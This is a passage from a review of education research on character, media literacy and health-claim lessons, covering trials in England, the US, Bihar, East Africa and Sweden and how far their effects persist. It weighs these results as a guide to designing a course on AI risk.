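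In the comparison schools, 20% to 36% of teachers reported activities that served a character education goal, against 68% to 72% in the programme schools. The trial therefore measured the value of doing more of something that many schools already did. The programmes did not change how teachers ran their classrooms, for instance by involving pupils more in decisions. Three years may have been too short for slow benefits to appear, as supporters argued, but teachers reported more support from pupils in the first two years and no difference in the third, which is the opposite of a slow build-up.

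### Why small studies and large trials disagree

These results look odd beside the wider literature. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs*, combined 214 studies with 307,512 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 SD. Moral dilemma discussion was one of three approaches that did better than average in several analyses. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results were missing from the published literature. Correcting for this lowered the average effect, but it stayed above zero.

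Besides missing studies, part of the explanation is that funders and schools choose to expand programmes that did well in an early trial, which favours trials in which chance inflated the result. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 large trials and found a mean effect of 0.06 SD. The average confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.30 SD wide. At that precision, an estimate must be at least about 0.15 SD to rule out zero. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, any estimate that large overstates it at least two and a half times. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) applies this reasoning to 22 promising trials from the Education Endowment Foundation and estimates that their effects were exaggerated by 52% or more on average.

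The measured effect also depends on the test. Sims, Anders and colleagues report in *Experimental education research* that the typical effect is 0.17 SD on narrow tests and 0.10 SD on broad ones, presumably because narrow tests are closer to what the programme teaches. Early studies of Philosophy for Children fit this pattern, since those that used the reasoning test made for its curriculum found larger effects than those that tested literacy and numeracy. A narrow test can be fair, because it makes little sense to judge lessons about promises by reading comprehension, or lessons about AI risk by a maths exam. But a test is too close to the lessons if only students who took them know its vocabulary.

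Developers tend to favour poor delivery as the explanation, and it was clearly a problem in the larger English trial, but it can't account for everything. If the 2015 reading effect of 0.12 SD had been real, and had appeared in full in the 40 schools that delivered the programme properly and not at all in the other 35, the average would still have been about 0.06. Philosophy for Children probably became less effective when it spread to more schools, but its effect on reading and maths may always have been small.

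An effect of 0.24 SD is therefore an optimistic expectation for a course on AI risk. An early trial in a few enthusiastic schools would almost certainly produce a larger effect than a national programme could sustain.

### Secondary school programmes months later

Philosophy for Children and the American character programmes were for primary pupils. The best evidence on teenagers comes from a review by Mertens and colleagues (2022) of 54 controlled studies of whole-class programmes in secondary schools, all of which included a delayed test. The studies covered 51,017 students, whose average age was between 13 and 14. The typical programme had 11 sessions, and the delayed test came an average of 28 weeks after the teaching ended, with a range of two weeks to about two years.

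Small effects remained at follow-up. The average was 0.19 SD for outcomes involving a student's own feelings and self-control, ranging from 0.08 for problems such as anxiety to 0.23. For outcomes involving relations with other people, such as aggression and social competence, it was 0.16, ranging from 0.10 to 0.19. Both averages are close to the 0.17 that the forecasting rule from younger children predicts for an effect that starts at Brown and colleagues' 0.24. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the two reviews cover different programmes and outcomes. The size of most effects did not depend on how long researchers waited to measure them, but the effect on social competence shrank with time and the effect on general wellbeing grew.

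Mertens and colleagues also compared programmes with and without group discussion. Discussion had no significant association with the overall effect in either group of outcomes. Programmes that used it had stronger effects on anxiety and similar problems at the delayed test. They also tended to have stronger effects on self-control and weaker effects on social competence, but neither of these associations reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

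These comparisons are between whole programmes that differed in many other ways, so they don't show that discussion caused any of the differences. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a good discussion may need a skilled leader and students who already have some social competence, which seems plausible for a class of 13-year-olds talking about their emotions. Their finding is weak evidence against discussing moral dilemmas, because they did not look at moral reasoning. Randomised trials in the 2026 review of ethics education support that kind of discussion.

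## A media literacy course in 583 villages in Bihar, India

Large trials of school programmes usually find small effects, as those of philosophy lessons in England and character education in the United States did. A media literacy course in Bihar, India's poorest state, had better results. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the course with about 13,500 teenagers. Four months after it ended, students who had taken it were still better than others at telling true health claims from false ones. They were also better at judging political claims, which the course had not covered. A course on AI risk would also need this kind of transfer to topics it had not taught.

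### Four sessions in a village library

False health claims are widespread in Bihar. In the comparison group, 55% of students believed that exorcism can cure a snake bite. Only 19% of the students used the internet and about 10% owned a phone, so they heard most of these claims from relatives and neighbours.

Staff of Jeevika, a state agency for rural livelihoods, visited homes in 583 villages and offered students in grades 8 to 12 a free government certificate course. They listed 20 to 25 interested households in each village. The researchers then randomly assigned about half the villages to media literacy and the rest to conversational English. Students didn't know which course they would take until the first session. Both groups got a certificate, new classmates and the same number of lessons, so the novelty of an extra course can't explain a difference between them.

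Each course had four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks, held after school in community libraries. In the first media literacy session, teachers explained what misinformation is and the harm it had done in India, such as vaccine refusal and violence. The second covered bias, including people's tendency to accept whatever confirms their beliefs and the slant in news reports. In the third, students learned how to judge a source, check a claim and decide whether to pass it on. For example, they learned to trace where a photograph had first appeared and to look for the label that WhatsApp puts on messages forwarded many times. The fourth covered vaccines and how to talk to relatives about false claims, in a society where children are not supposed to contradict adults. One student played a parent who repeats a false claim at a family dinner, and another played the child.

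The teachers taught students questions to ask about any claim, such as whether its tone was meant to stir emotion and whether the speaker had any expertise in the subject. They did not tell students which newspapers or channels to trust. Students took home a summary sheet after each session, and between sessions they wrote stories and discussed the lessons with their families.

### Results at the end of the course

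In the weeks after the last session, interviewers visited 12,008 of the students at home. Each student rated the accuracy of eight health stories, four true and four false, only two of which had come up in class. Students from the media literacy villages scored 0.32 SD higher on discernment, and the result held without the two stories from class. The largest gain was on the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 (0.44 SD) and the smallest on the claim that mobile phone towers cause cancer (0.18 SD).

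These figures include students who missed sessions. On average, students attended three of the four sessions, and 53% attended all four. The researchers estimate that attending the whole course raised discernment by about 0.40 SD.

The true stories were too easy to test much. For example, nearly everyone in both groups believed the one stating that smoking causes lung cancer. The discernment score therefore mainly reflects how well students rejected the false stories, where the taught students were 0.50 SD ahead. The taught students also believed the true stories slightly less than the comparison students did (by 0.08 SD). Amar and colleagues consider a little extra doubt acceptable in a place where students believe nearly everything they hear. That may be right for Bihar, but harder true stories would have better shown whether students were weighing claims or had just become more suspicious.

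The course also improved students' health preferences and their judgement of sources, by 0.21 SD each. The change in health preferences included less reliance on alternative medicine for serious illnesses and more confidence in vaccines. Students became more selective about which stories they would share, by 0.21 SD.

Overall, the course did not make students more likely than a comparison group to act against misinformation. Amar and colleagues let every student choose between lottery entries for a subscription to a serious newspaper or to an entertainment magazine, and asked whether they would volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who correct rumours in a crisis. Boys became more willing to act while girls did not, which the researchers attribute to norms that discourage girls from speaking up in public. However, a gap this large between boys' and girls' gains on these two measures would arise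 by chance about 15% of the time. The gap was clear only for self-reported attitudes and habits, such as checking facts and not passing on a friend's false story.

Students who took the course also did no better than the comparison group on questions about the concepts of bias, although the second session had covered them. They had learned to use the ideas without remembering the definitions. A school that gave only a written exam on key terms might have concluded that the course had failed.

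### Four months later

Interviewers later phoned a random sample of the students and reached 2,059 of them, an average of about four months after the course. They could not reach another 2,874 households, but the students they reached were much like the others. The table compares the results with the rule for forecasting delayed effects that Watts and colleagues derived from trials with young children.

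| Outcome | End of course (SD) | Four months later (SD) | Forecast by the rule (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rejecting false health stories | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Judging the reliability of sources | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

For discernment, the persistence rate was 81%, against a forecast of about 65%. This probably doesn't mean that the effect lasted unusually well. The forecasting rule applies to tests after six to twelve months, and the effect in Bihar had less time to fade. The estimate's range (roughly 0.17 to 0.35) also includes the forecast.

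Four months later, about half the gain in students' judgement of sources had faded. Students who had taken the course still distrusted unreliable sources more (by 0.14 SD), but they also seemed to trust reliable ones a little less (by 0.07 SD, which could be chance). Their extra doubt about true health stories may also have persisted. Amar and colleagues suggest it was temporary because it was no longer statistically detectable in the second survey, but that survey had about a sixth as many students, and the estimate had hardly changed, from 0.08 to 0.06 SD.

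### From health claims to political claims

India held a general election between the two surveys, and the researchers added true and false political stories that had spread during the campaign to the second survey. The teachers could not have discussed these stories, and the researchers had kept politics out of the course because the state government was a partner. Even so, students who had taken the course were 0.31 SD better at telling the true stories from the false ones.

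That is slightly more than their advantage on health stories, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Nobody tested political discernment at the end of the course, so it isn't clear whether this effect had faded, held steady or grown.

All of the students' gain on political stories came from rejecting false ones. They believed true political stories about as often as the comparison group did (a difference of 0.01 SD), which suggests they had not simply learned to answer "false" more often. A student who had learned to distrust an alarming message about a disease could plausibly have applied the same caution to one about a candidate.

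The two subjects were closer than "health to politics" suggests. The first session dealt with doctored images on WhatsApp, and the second covered news bias, with the scapegoating of minorities as an example. Students also did the same task in both subjects, rating short claims that fact-checkers could settle. A student who can do this might not be able to judge whether a company's safety tests are adequate. The result is still some of the best evidence in this field that teenagers can apply a skill to a new subject months after a short course.

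Party loyalty might have limited the transfer, because people find it harder to reject false claims that favour their own side. Amar and colleagues found no sign that the course's effect depended on which party a family supported. But they inferred each family's party from local leaders' accounts of how its sub-caste voted, and they made the comparison using the first survey, which had no political stories. It is therefore unknown whether supporters of the ruling party became better at rejecting false stories that favoured it.

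The interviewers also questioned one parent or guardian of each student. Those whose children had taken the media literacy course were 0.27 SD better at telling true health stories from false ones, and they were no more doubtful of the true ones. Surprisingly, these parents gained as much as their children without attending a lesson. The summary sheets and the homework that involved families may explain this, or some parents might have overheard a child's answers on a shared phone. The researchers found robust effects on parents only for health stories, so there is no comparable evidence that political discernment spread within families.

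### Why single lessons had achieved less

Earlier attempts in similar places had been much shorter. Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a lesson of up to an hour in Gaya, a city in Bihar, during the 2019 election. Interviewers visited 1,224 adults who had their own phones and used WhatsApp. They showed the taught group how to search for the origin of an image and use a fact-checking website, then explained why four political stories were false. The comparison group had a lesson on plastic pollution. Two weeks later, the taught group was no better at identifying false stories. Supporters of the ruling party who took the lesson became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their party.

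According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a set of written tips helped Americans and highly educated Indians tell true news from false, but did not help a largely rural sample in northern India. Several weeks later, only the Americans still showed a gain. In Pakistan, *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) tested lessons for people with little digital experience and found no improvement among women.

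Some earlier media literacy trials in the global South found positive effects, although Amar and colleagues write that none did and take their own result as evidence for longer courses. A review of nine trials by Democratic Erosion (2024), an academic consortium that studies threats to democracy, counted four with positive effects, two with none and three with mixed results. In one trial in Kenya, about 9,000 people recruited through Facebook received one text message a day for five days, and their discernment was still better 7 to 11 weeks later. The review found no evidence that intensive lessons worked better than brief ones, though it noted that some programmes in use are more intensive than any it reviewed. It also found that lessons tended to work better for people with more education and digital experience.

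The Gaya lesson and the later trial differed in more than length. In Gaya, participants were adults judging political stories during an election. They also had little room to improve, because on average they already identified about 10 of the 12 false stories. The teenagers in the later trial were judging health claims that many of them believed. Having several sessions probably helped, since students had time to practise and to discuss the lessons at home, but the comparison can't show how much.

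In *Mercury Project Findings* (2025), the funder, the Social Science Research Council, compared the Bihar course with short videos on health information in Sierra Leone. The course improved discernment by 35%, against 12% for the videos, but the videos increased people's preference for sharing true stories slightly more, by 32% against 27%. These percentages depend on the comparison group's score, so they are a poor guide to which method is better.

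### What made the course work

The researchers tested the course as a whole. When they grouped students by attendance, they found effects only among those who had attended at least two sessions, and for most outcomes at least three. This doesn't prove that the extra sessions mattered, because keener students attend more often.

The teachers may have mattered a great deal. A media literacy organisation picked 50 from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. The researchers recruited the English teachers separately. Excellent English teaching would not have led students to doubt exorcism, so teacher quality can't explain the whole result, but it may explain much of its size. Amar and colleagues put the cost at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if public school teachers took over, excluding start-up costs. Nobody has tested the cheaper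 version, and teachers in Bihar's public schools are often overburdened or absent.

Official backing can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, since the English course had it too. But it may have made students and parents take the lessons more seriously. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the most important lesson of the study. The drawback of official backing was that it kept politics out of the classroom. A government that sponsored a course on AI risk might similarly prefer that students not discuss how well it oversees AI companies.

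The course seems likely to have an effect smaller than 0.32 SD in richer countries where teenagers spend hours a day online, even if its questions about tone and expertise are useful for judging online claims. Amar and colleagues see no reason why it should fail in richer countries with engaging schools and trusted institutions, and its effects in Bihar did not depend on whether a household had mobile internet, although few households did. But the course was a rare opportunity for these students, and over 95% of parents in both groups said they would enrol their children again. It would probably stand out less in a school with many other well-taught lessons, and students who already reject most obvious falsehoods would have less to gain.

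The four-month survey is the team's longest reported follow-up. In The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, Amar says it is still unknown whether the effects last longer, whether the course would work in other Indian states and how teachers should adapt it to misinformation made with AI. Badrinathan says the team's next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools, to find out which one makes such courses work. It will not retest the Bihar students.

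## Lessons on judging health claims in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

A team from Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Norway tested the Informed Health Choices lessons, which teach teenagers to judge claims about medical treatments, in 244 secondary schools. The team retested students after a year, compared with four months in the Bihar study. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, found that much of a very large effect remained. How much remained depends on the measure, and the size of the effect depends partly on a test that the team wrote itself.

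### Nine concepts in ten lessons

The team uses "treatment" for anything people do to stay healthy or get better, from surgery to herbal tea. Its ten lessons cover nine concepts:

1. Treatments can do harm.
2. Treatments seldom have large, dramatic effects.
3. Nobody can tell what a treatment does without a comparison.
4. One person's experience is not enough to go on.
5. A new or technologically impressive treatment is not necessarily better.
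6. A widely used treatment is not necessarily helpful or safe.
7. In a fair comparison, the groups of people are similar.
8. Small studies can mislead.
9. People should weigh the benefits and savings of a treatment against its harms and costs.

To teach the seventh concept, a teacher might tell the class about a trader who sells a herbal drink against malaria. Last year, 4 of 40 families who bought the drink had a case of malaria, compared with 12 of 40 families who did not buy it. One student says the drink obviously works. Another asks who bought it, and the class realises that families with money for the drink could probably also afford mosquito nets, so they would have had less malaria even if the drink were useless. The teacher asks how to make the comparison fairer, and someone suggests drawing lots to decide who gets the drink, so that families with nets end up in both groups. The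 same reasoning would help a student who reads that a company's new AI model has had fewer complaints than the old one, when only the company's most experienced customers have tried the new one.

One teacher from each school attended a workshop of two or three days, led by teachers who had helped develop or pilot the lessons. The lesson plans open in a web browser on a phone or computer, and teachers without a projector can use a blackboard version. Each lesson was meant to take 40 minutes, for a total of about seven hours, but teachers generally needed longer and sometimes spent two hours on a lesson. They often chose whole-class discussion over small groups, which take more time and are harder to supervise.

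### What students knew after a term and after a year

In 2022 the researchers randomly assigned half the schools to the lessons, while the other half followed the normal curriculum. At the end of the term, 11,344 students with an average age of nearly 16 took a test of 18 multiple-choice questions, two on each concept. The passing mark was nine correct answers, and a student who guessed every answer would have about an 11% chance of passing.

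Among the taught students, 58.1% passed, compared with 25.7% of the others. After adjustment for differences between schools, the gap was 33.3 percentage points. Chesire and colleagues also report an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of passing (the number who passed divided by the number who failed). The raw figures give odds of about 1.39 for taught students and 0.35 for the others, a ratio of 4. The researchers' adjusted estimate, averaged over the three countries, is 5.5.

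A year later, the pass rate was 25.6 percentage points higher among taught students than untaught students, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The gap ranged from 20.8 points in Kenya to 31.8 in Rwanda, where untaught students had the lowest scores. In Uganda, 53% of taught students and 33% of untaught students passed, according to *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention* (Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues, 2025).

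Chesire and colleagues put "learning retention" at 88.3%. They took the pass rate in the taught schools, subtracted the 10.76% who would pass by guessing, and divided the later figure by the earlier one:

(52.6 − 10.76) / (58.1 − 10.76) ≈ 0.88

This calculation leaves out the untaught students, whose pass rate rose from 25.7% to 28.7% over the year. The lessons therefore probably don't account for everything the taught students "retained". A persistence rate avoids this problem by using the gap between the groups.

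Researchers can convert that gap to an effect size by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.551, which assumes that students' underlying ability follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. An odds ratio of 5.5 gives 0.94 SD, and 3.6 gives 0.71 SD. The average scores support the second figure. After a year, taught students were 12.3 percentage points ahead, and the untaught students' scores had an SD of 16.8 points, which gives a difference of 0.73 SD.

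| Measure | End of term | One year later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught students' pass rate, less guessing | 47.3% | 41.8% | 88% |
| Gap in pass rates | 33.3 points | 25.6 points | 77% |
| Effect size from odds ratios | 0.94 SD | 0.71 SD | 75% |
| Gap in average scores | 17.5 points | 12.3 points | 70% |

A persistence rate of about 75% is still high. Under the rule that Watts and colleagues derived from trials with younger children, an effect of 0.94 SD would fall to 0.49 SD, about half, after six to twelve months. Whether the observed 0.71 SD differs from that forecast by more than chance depends on the analysis. When Chesire and colleagues treated the three countries as a sample from many, the plausible range for the odds ratio was 1.9 to 7.1, or 0.35 to 1.08 SD, which includes the forecast. When they assumed the same effect in all three countries, the range was about 0.59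 to 0.84 SD, which excludes it. The students in these schools probably kept more than the rule predicts, but a ministry of education elsewhere should not plan on it.

Students kept most of what they had learned about each concept. The one apparent exception is the idea that treatments seldom have dramatic effects, but the published retention of 49.7% seems to be a mistake. The calculation uses 21.3% as the share of taught students who answered both questions correctly after a year. The counts and another passage in the same paper give 29.4%, which makes retention about 89%.

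Of the students who took the lessons, 42% failed the test right afterward and 47% failed it a year later. Girls probably gained less than boys, and students in larger classes gained less than those in smaller ones. The team concludes that students need more than seven hours of teaching, with later lessons to reinforce the first ones.

### An earlier trial with younger children

An earlier trial in Uganda shows even more clearly why the untaught group matters. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for children aged 10 to 12, tested in 120 schools. It covered twelve concepts in nine double lessons, with a comic-book story and an exercise book for every child. At the end of the term, 69.0% of the taught children passed a 24-question test, compared with 26.8% of the untaught children.

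After a year, the share of taught children who passed had risen to 80.1%, so retention would be over 100% by the measure used in the secondary trials. But the pass rate among untaught children had risen much more, to 51.5%, so the adjusted gap shrank from 49.8 to 39.5 points and the persistence rate was about 79%. Nsangi and colleagues could not explain why the untaught children improved so much. These children may have learned something from taking the first test, although the researchers think this unlikely.

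Chesire and colleagues suggest that the primary lessons may have lasted better because they took about twelve hours and the exercise books gave children regular practice in answering questions. The team also looked for ways to help students remember, but only 21 of 326 reviews of teaching methods had measured retention. Testing students on what they had learned was one of only two relevant methods that seemed to help. The secondary lessons included two quizzes, but schools rarely printed them because of the cost.

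### The students who missed the second test

In the secondary trials, 27% of the students did not take the test a year later, probably because they had changed schools or dropped out. Two outside assessors therefore lowered their rating of the evidence from high to moderate certainty. The share of missing students was similar in schools that taught the lessons (26.5%) and schools that did not (27.9%). To see how much the small difference could matter, the team removed the highest-scoring students who had been taught the lessons until both groups had lost the same share. This reduced the gap in average scores from 12.3 points to 11.1.

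This check addresses only unequal losses, so it can't show whether students who left school, and no longer had teachers' help, had forgotten more than those who stayed. The estimate therefore applies best to students who remain in school.

The same check is much less reassuring for the primary trial. Only 62% of the taught children and 45% of the untaught ones took the second test, and in the worst case the gap in average scores falls from 16.7 points to 6.4. Nsangi and colleagues consider this case unlikely because it assumes that the missing children from schools without the lessons would have scored as well as the best of the taught children.

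### A test written to match the lessons

The end-of-term effect of 0.94 SD is about three times the effect of the Bihar course on students' judgement of health stories. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, because the people who designed the secondary lessons also wrote the questions, and none of the three countries was teaching these concepts in its schools. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments*, Slavin and Madden (2009) discuss the problem of comparing educational programmes using tests of content that only the programme group has had a chance to learn.

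Tests written by a programme's own researchers can greatly inflate its measured effects. Halpin's *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses* gives an example in which the effect is 0.30 SD on the researchers' test and 0.05 SD on an independent one. Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026) analysed 54 outcomes from 32 trials and found that effects were on average 0.14 SD larger on researchers' own tests. Earlier reviews often found effects twice as large on researchers' tests as on independent ones.

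One suspected cause of the inflation is that taught students do especially well on a few questions that resemble the lessons, without improving on other questions that test the same skill. This accounts for 68% of the difference in Halpin's example. Gilbert and Soland looked at how unevenly students gained across questions and could explain only about 15% of the inflation that way, so most of it remains unexplained.

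If the one-year effect in East Africa were half as large on an independent test, it would be about 0.35 SD, close to the Bihar result. That is a rough guess, but a better basis for planning a course than 0.71. It would still be wrong to dismiss the original test. Teachers did not see the questions until the end of the term, and the researchers collected every copy afterwards, so nobody could drill students on the answers. Watts and colleagues mention a worry that "teaching to the test" produces hollow effects that fade quickly, but this effect faded more slowly than their rule predicts.

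Two questions in the primary trial tested a concept the lessons had left out, that an improvement after a treatment need not be due to the treatment. After a year, 36.4% of the taught children answered both correctly, against 27.3% of the others. The gap was larger on most of the taught concepts, often more than twice as large. The children seem to have transferred some of what they learned, though these two questions were in the same test and format as those on the taught concepts.

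### Claims and choices outside the classroom

A better check on the secondary lessons is a "diary" that the researchers gave to ten randomly chosen students in each school a year later. Students had to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Of all the students who filled in the diary, 23% of the taught group and 12% of the untaught group completed these steps and judged the claim's reliability correctly. Chesire and colleagues report higher figures, 62% and 42%, because they count only students who had got the earlier steps right.

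A few hours of lessons nearly doubled the success rate on real claims, which is impressive. But three quarters of the taught students could not do the whole task, although more than half had passed the multiple-choice test. The team had not validated its scoring rules for the diary, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The diary also asked students whether they would follow the health advice in the claim, and why. Taught students mentioned the claim's reliability a little more often than the others (42% against 34%) and their own experience or that of people they knew a little less often (84% against 90%), but chance could explain both differences. Some taught students had apparently learned to recognise a weak claim without learning to base a decision on that judgement.

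Nobody observed what students did when they were ill. Taught students were 10 percentage points more likely to say that they would find out whether a claim rested on a study comparing treatments, but the experiments with the film about meat show that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the primary trial, 54% of taught children and 49% of untaught children said they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard, a difference that could be due to chance.

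The teachers improved more than their students did. A year later, 73% of the trained teachers answered at least 14 of the 18 questions correctly, compared with 12.5% of teachers in the other schools, and 91% of the trained teachers said they had used what they learned when teaching other subjects. Students may therefore have kept hearing about fair comparisons after the ten lessons ended, which might help explain why the effect on them faded slowly. If so, a visiting expert who gave the same lessons and left would achieve less.

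The lessons also had side effects, which the researchers asked about only in the taught schools. About 77% of students said they had challenged a teacher because of what they learned. Most teachers did not mind, but 10% disliked it. More seriously, half the teachers had seen students rely on false claims that the lessons had used as examples of unreliable ones. Students can remember a claim and forget why the teacher mentioned it. A teacher who invents a misleading company statement for a lesson on AI risk should therefore remind the class more than once that it is misleading.

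## Source checking and misinformation games in American, Canadian and Swedish schools

The health lessons in East Africa taught students to judge a claim by the evidence behind it. Readers often can't do this because the evidence is too technical or the author doesn't show it. Professional fact-checkers start by asking who is making the claim and what others say about that source. Some researchers have turned this habit into school lessons, and others have tried games in which students practise manipulation. Both can change people's test results soon afterwards, but there is much less evidence that students keep checking months later.

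### Leaving the page

Suppose a 15-year-old is reading about global warming and finds the website of an organisation called Friends of Science. The address ends in .org, the articles cite scientific studies and the staff have advanced degrees. But everything she reads there comes from the organisation itself. She opens a new tab, searches for the organisation's name and reads its Wikipedia entry. Within a minute or two she learns that it denies humans are responsible for climate change and gets funding from the fossil fuel industry, so she looks for a better source. This is called lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it before trusting it.

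*Measuring what matters* reports how one American teacher's ninth-grade students handled this task or a similar one, with a live internet connection. Before the lessons, 8 of 109 answers (7%) showed any attempt to look the site up elsewhere. After five one-hour lessons spread over a school year, 67 (61%) did. Before the lessons, one student called the site reliable, partly because of its .org address. Afterward, the same student called it unreliable, saying that Wikipedia described it as rejecting scientific evidence and that the fossil fuel industry largely funded it. Some students left the site to check it but misunderstood what they found, and got the answer wrong because they treated funding from large companies like Exxon Mobil as a sign of credibility.

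Sam Wineburg, the Stanford education professor whose research on fact-checkers led to these lessons, thinks students should spend less effort on an unfamiliar page. *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better* (Wineburg, 2023) describes a Wisconsin class that compared two nutrition websites. Nearly two-thirds of the students preferred the site of the International Life Sciences Institute, which is funded by food companies and has cast doubt on advice to eat less sugar. They had studied its reports and noted its tax-exempt status and its 13 branches around the world, absorbing more of the institute's publicity the longer they read.

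### Six lessons in Lincoln and seven hours in Canada

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons in lateral reading in compulsory government classes in the city school district of Lincoln, Nebraska. Regular teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months, while 228 others took the normal course. An earlier pilot with 441 students on the West Coast had led the team to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

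In one lesson, a class compares two sources on malaria. The first is a charity's website, which looks amateurish, ends in .com and keeps asking for donations. The teacher examines the page in front of the class and learns nothing about who runs it. Groups of students then search elsewhere and find that it belongs to a respected British charity, which an independent evaluator rates as highly cost-effective. The second source is a tweet by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, who looks like an authority. Other sources show that he sells supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him about illegal health claims.

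The end-of-semester tests used real online material. Students had to explain, for instance, why a bank-sponsored article on young people's spending might not be trustworthy, and whether an anonymous photograph really showed flowers damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. *A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) reported early results for about 460 students. Those who had the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, against just over half a point for the others. Wineburg later wrote that the lessons nearly doubled students' ability to make wise choices. A gain of 2.5 points could do that only if students had started with about three points, and they would then have finished with less than half the available points.

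The researchers randomly assigned only six schools, so a difference between two or three of them could account for part of the gain. They also wrote both the lessons and the test, which tends to inflate effects. Preliminary evidence suggested that Black students and students who don't speak English at home gained less. Because the second test came at the end of the semester, the trial does not show whether the gain lasted.

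*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, evaluated CTRL-F, a programme of about seven hours that 2,278 middle and high school students completed, and retested some of them. Before the programme, students said they preferred some of the right strategies, but they rarely used them. According to CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, they read laterally 11% of the time before the programme and 59% afterwards. The share of answers that mentioned relevant context rose from 9% to 50%. These figures have no comparison group, but Brodsky and colleagues also compared 316 of the students with 287 other students who had the same teachers but had not taken the programme. Those who had taken it used lateral reading more.

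An average of six weeks later, 994 of the CTRL-F students took another test, and their gains had not shrunk. This is encouraging, but the 994 were fewer than half of those who took the course, and six weeks is short compared with the four months in Bihar or the year in East Africa. The result is also better evidence that students can check a source when tested than that they do so at home.

### The Bad News game and how fast its effect fades

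Prebunking shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. In the online game Bad News, players take the manipulator's role and spend about 15 minutes building an audience for false news. They learn six techniques, such as impersonating a trusted source, discrediting critics and spreading conspiracy theories.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, compared how fast three formats of prebunking lose their effect. One was a text warning about false claims that scientists disagree on climate change. The others were Bad News and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants got a reminder after eight or nine days. The effects below compare each group with people who had no prebunking:

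| Format | At once (SD) | After 8–9 days (SD) | After 29 days (SD) | After 29 days, with a reminder (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | No clear effect | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game had the largest effect at first but lost about two-thirds of it in nine days. People who played a second version of the game as a reminder scored 0.54 SD higher on a memory test of the techniques than people who had played once, but they were not clearly better at spotting misleading posts. The experiment had only 674 participants, so a small lasting effect may have gone undetected.

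The findings for the video conflict. Maertens and colleagues write that its effect lost statistical significance within two weeks without a reminder, but in their last experiment they still found an effect after 29 days. Reminders worked better for the video than for the game. After a month, the effect was 0.44 SD for people who saw a follow-up clip that repeated how to recognise manipulative language, compared with 0.25 for those who watched the original video again and 0.26 for those who saw a clip that only warned about the threat of misinformation, so remembering the content seems to matter more than feeling threatened.

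Taking a test can also work as a reminder. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarises an earlier experiment by Maertens and colleagues in which the benefit of a misinformation game had worn off after two months, but lasted three months among people who took repeated tests. Teachers could give short quizzes to help the lesson last. However, a trial that tests the same students four times may overstate how long the lesson would last in a school that never tests them again.

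Most studies of prebunking have tested adults, according to the review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Teenagers in a classroom might do better than adults because they can discuss the game with a teacher, or worse because they didn't choose to play it.

### Three kinds of teaching in one Swedish school

Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, compared prebunking, fact-checking and lessons within school subjects. They aimed to include all 50 classes of a Swedish upper secondary school. Students took tests in December 2023 and April 2024, the second of which the researchers describe as three months after the teaching. The analysis covers the 459 students from 43 classes who completed both tests. Their average age was about 17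 and a half.

In December, 198 of these students played Bad News for about half an hour. Their teachers then asked them which tricks they recognised from social media. Another 182 used the News Evaluator, a digital workshop in which students practise judging the credibility of news, and discussed how to stay up to date with reliable news. The remaining 79 did neither. Between January and March, 255 students also had lessons on misinformation in one or more of five subjects. In history they examined the online dispute over whether the botanist Carl Linnaeus was a racist and whether his monuments should come down. In art they manipulated images and learned to trace where a picture came from.

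Students rated how reliable they found various posts, from 1 to 7. Successful teaching would lower the ratings of false posts and raise the ratings of true ones. The table shows how much more the taught students' ratings changed than the comparison group's.

| Teaching | Items rated | Difference in change (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News | Three false tweets | −0.18, +0.20 and +0.02 |
| Bad News | One true tweet | −0.04 |
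| News Evaluator | One true Facebook post | +0.31 |
| News Evaluator | One false Facebook post | −0.07 |
| Subject lessons | All true items | +0.04 |
| Subject lessons | All false items | −0.01 |

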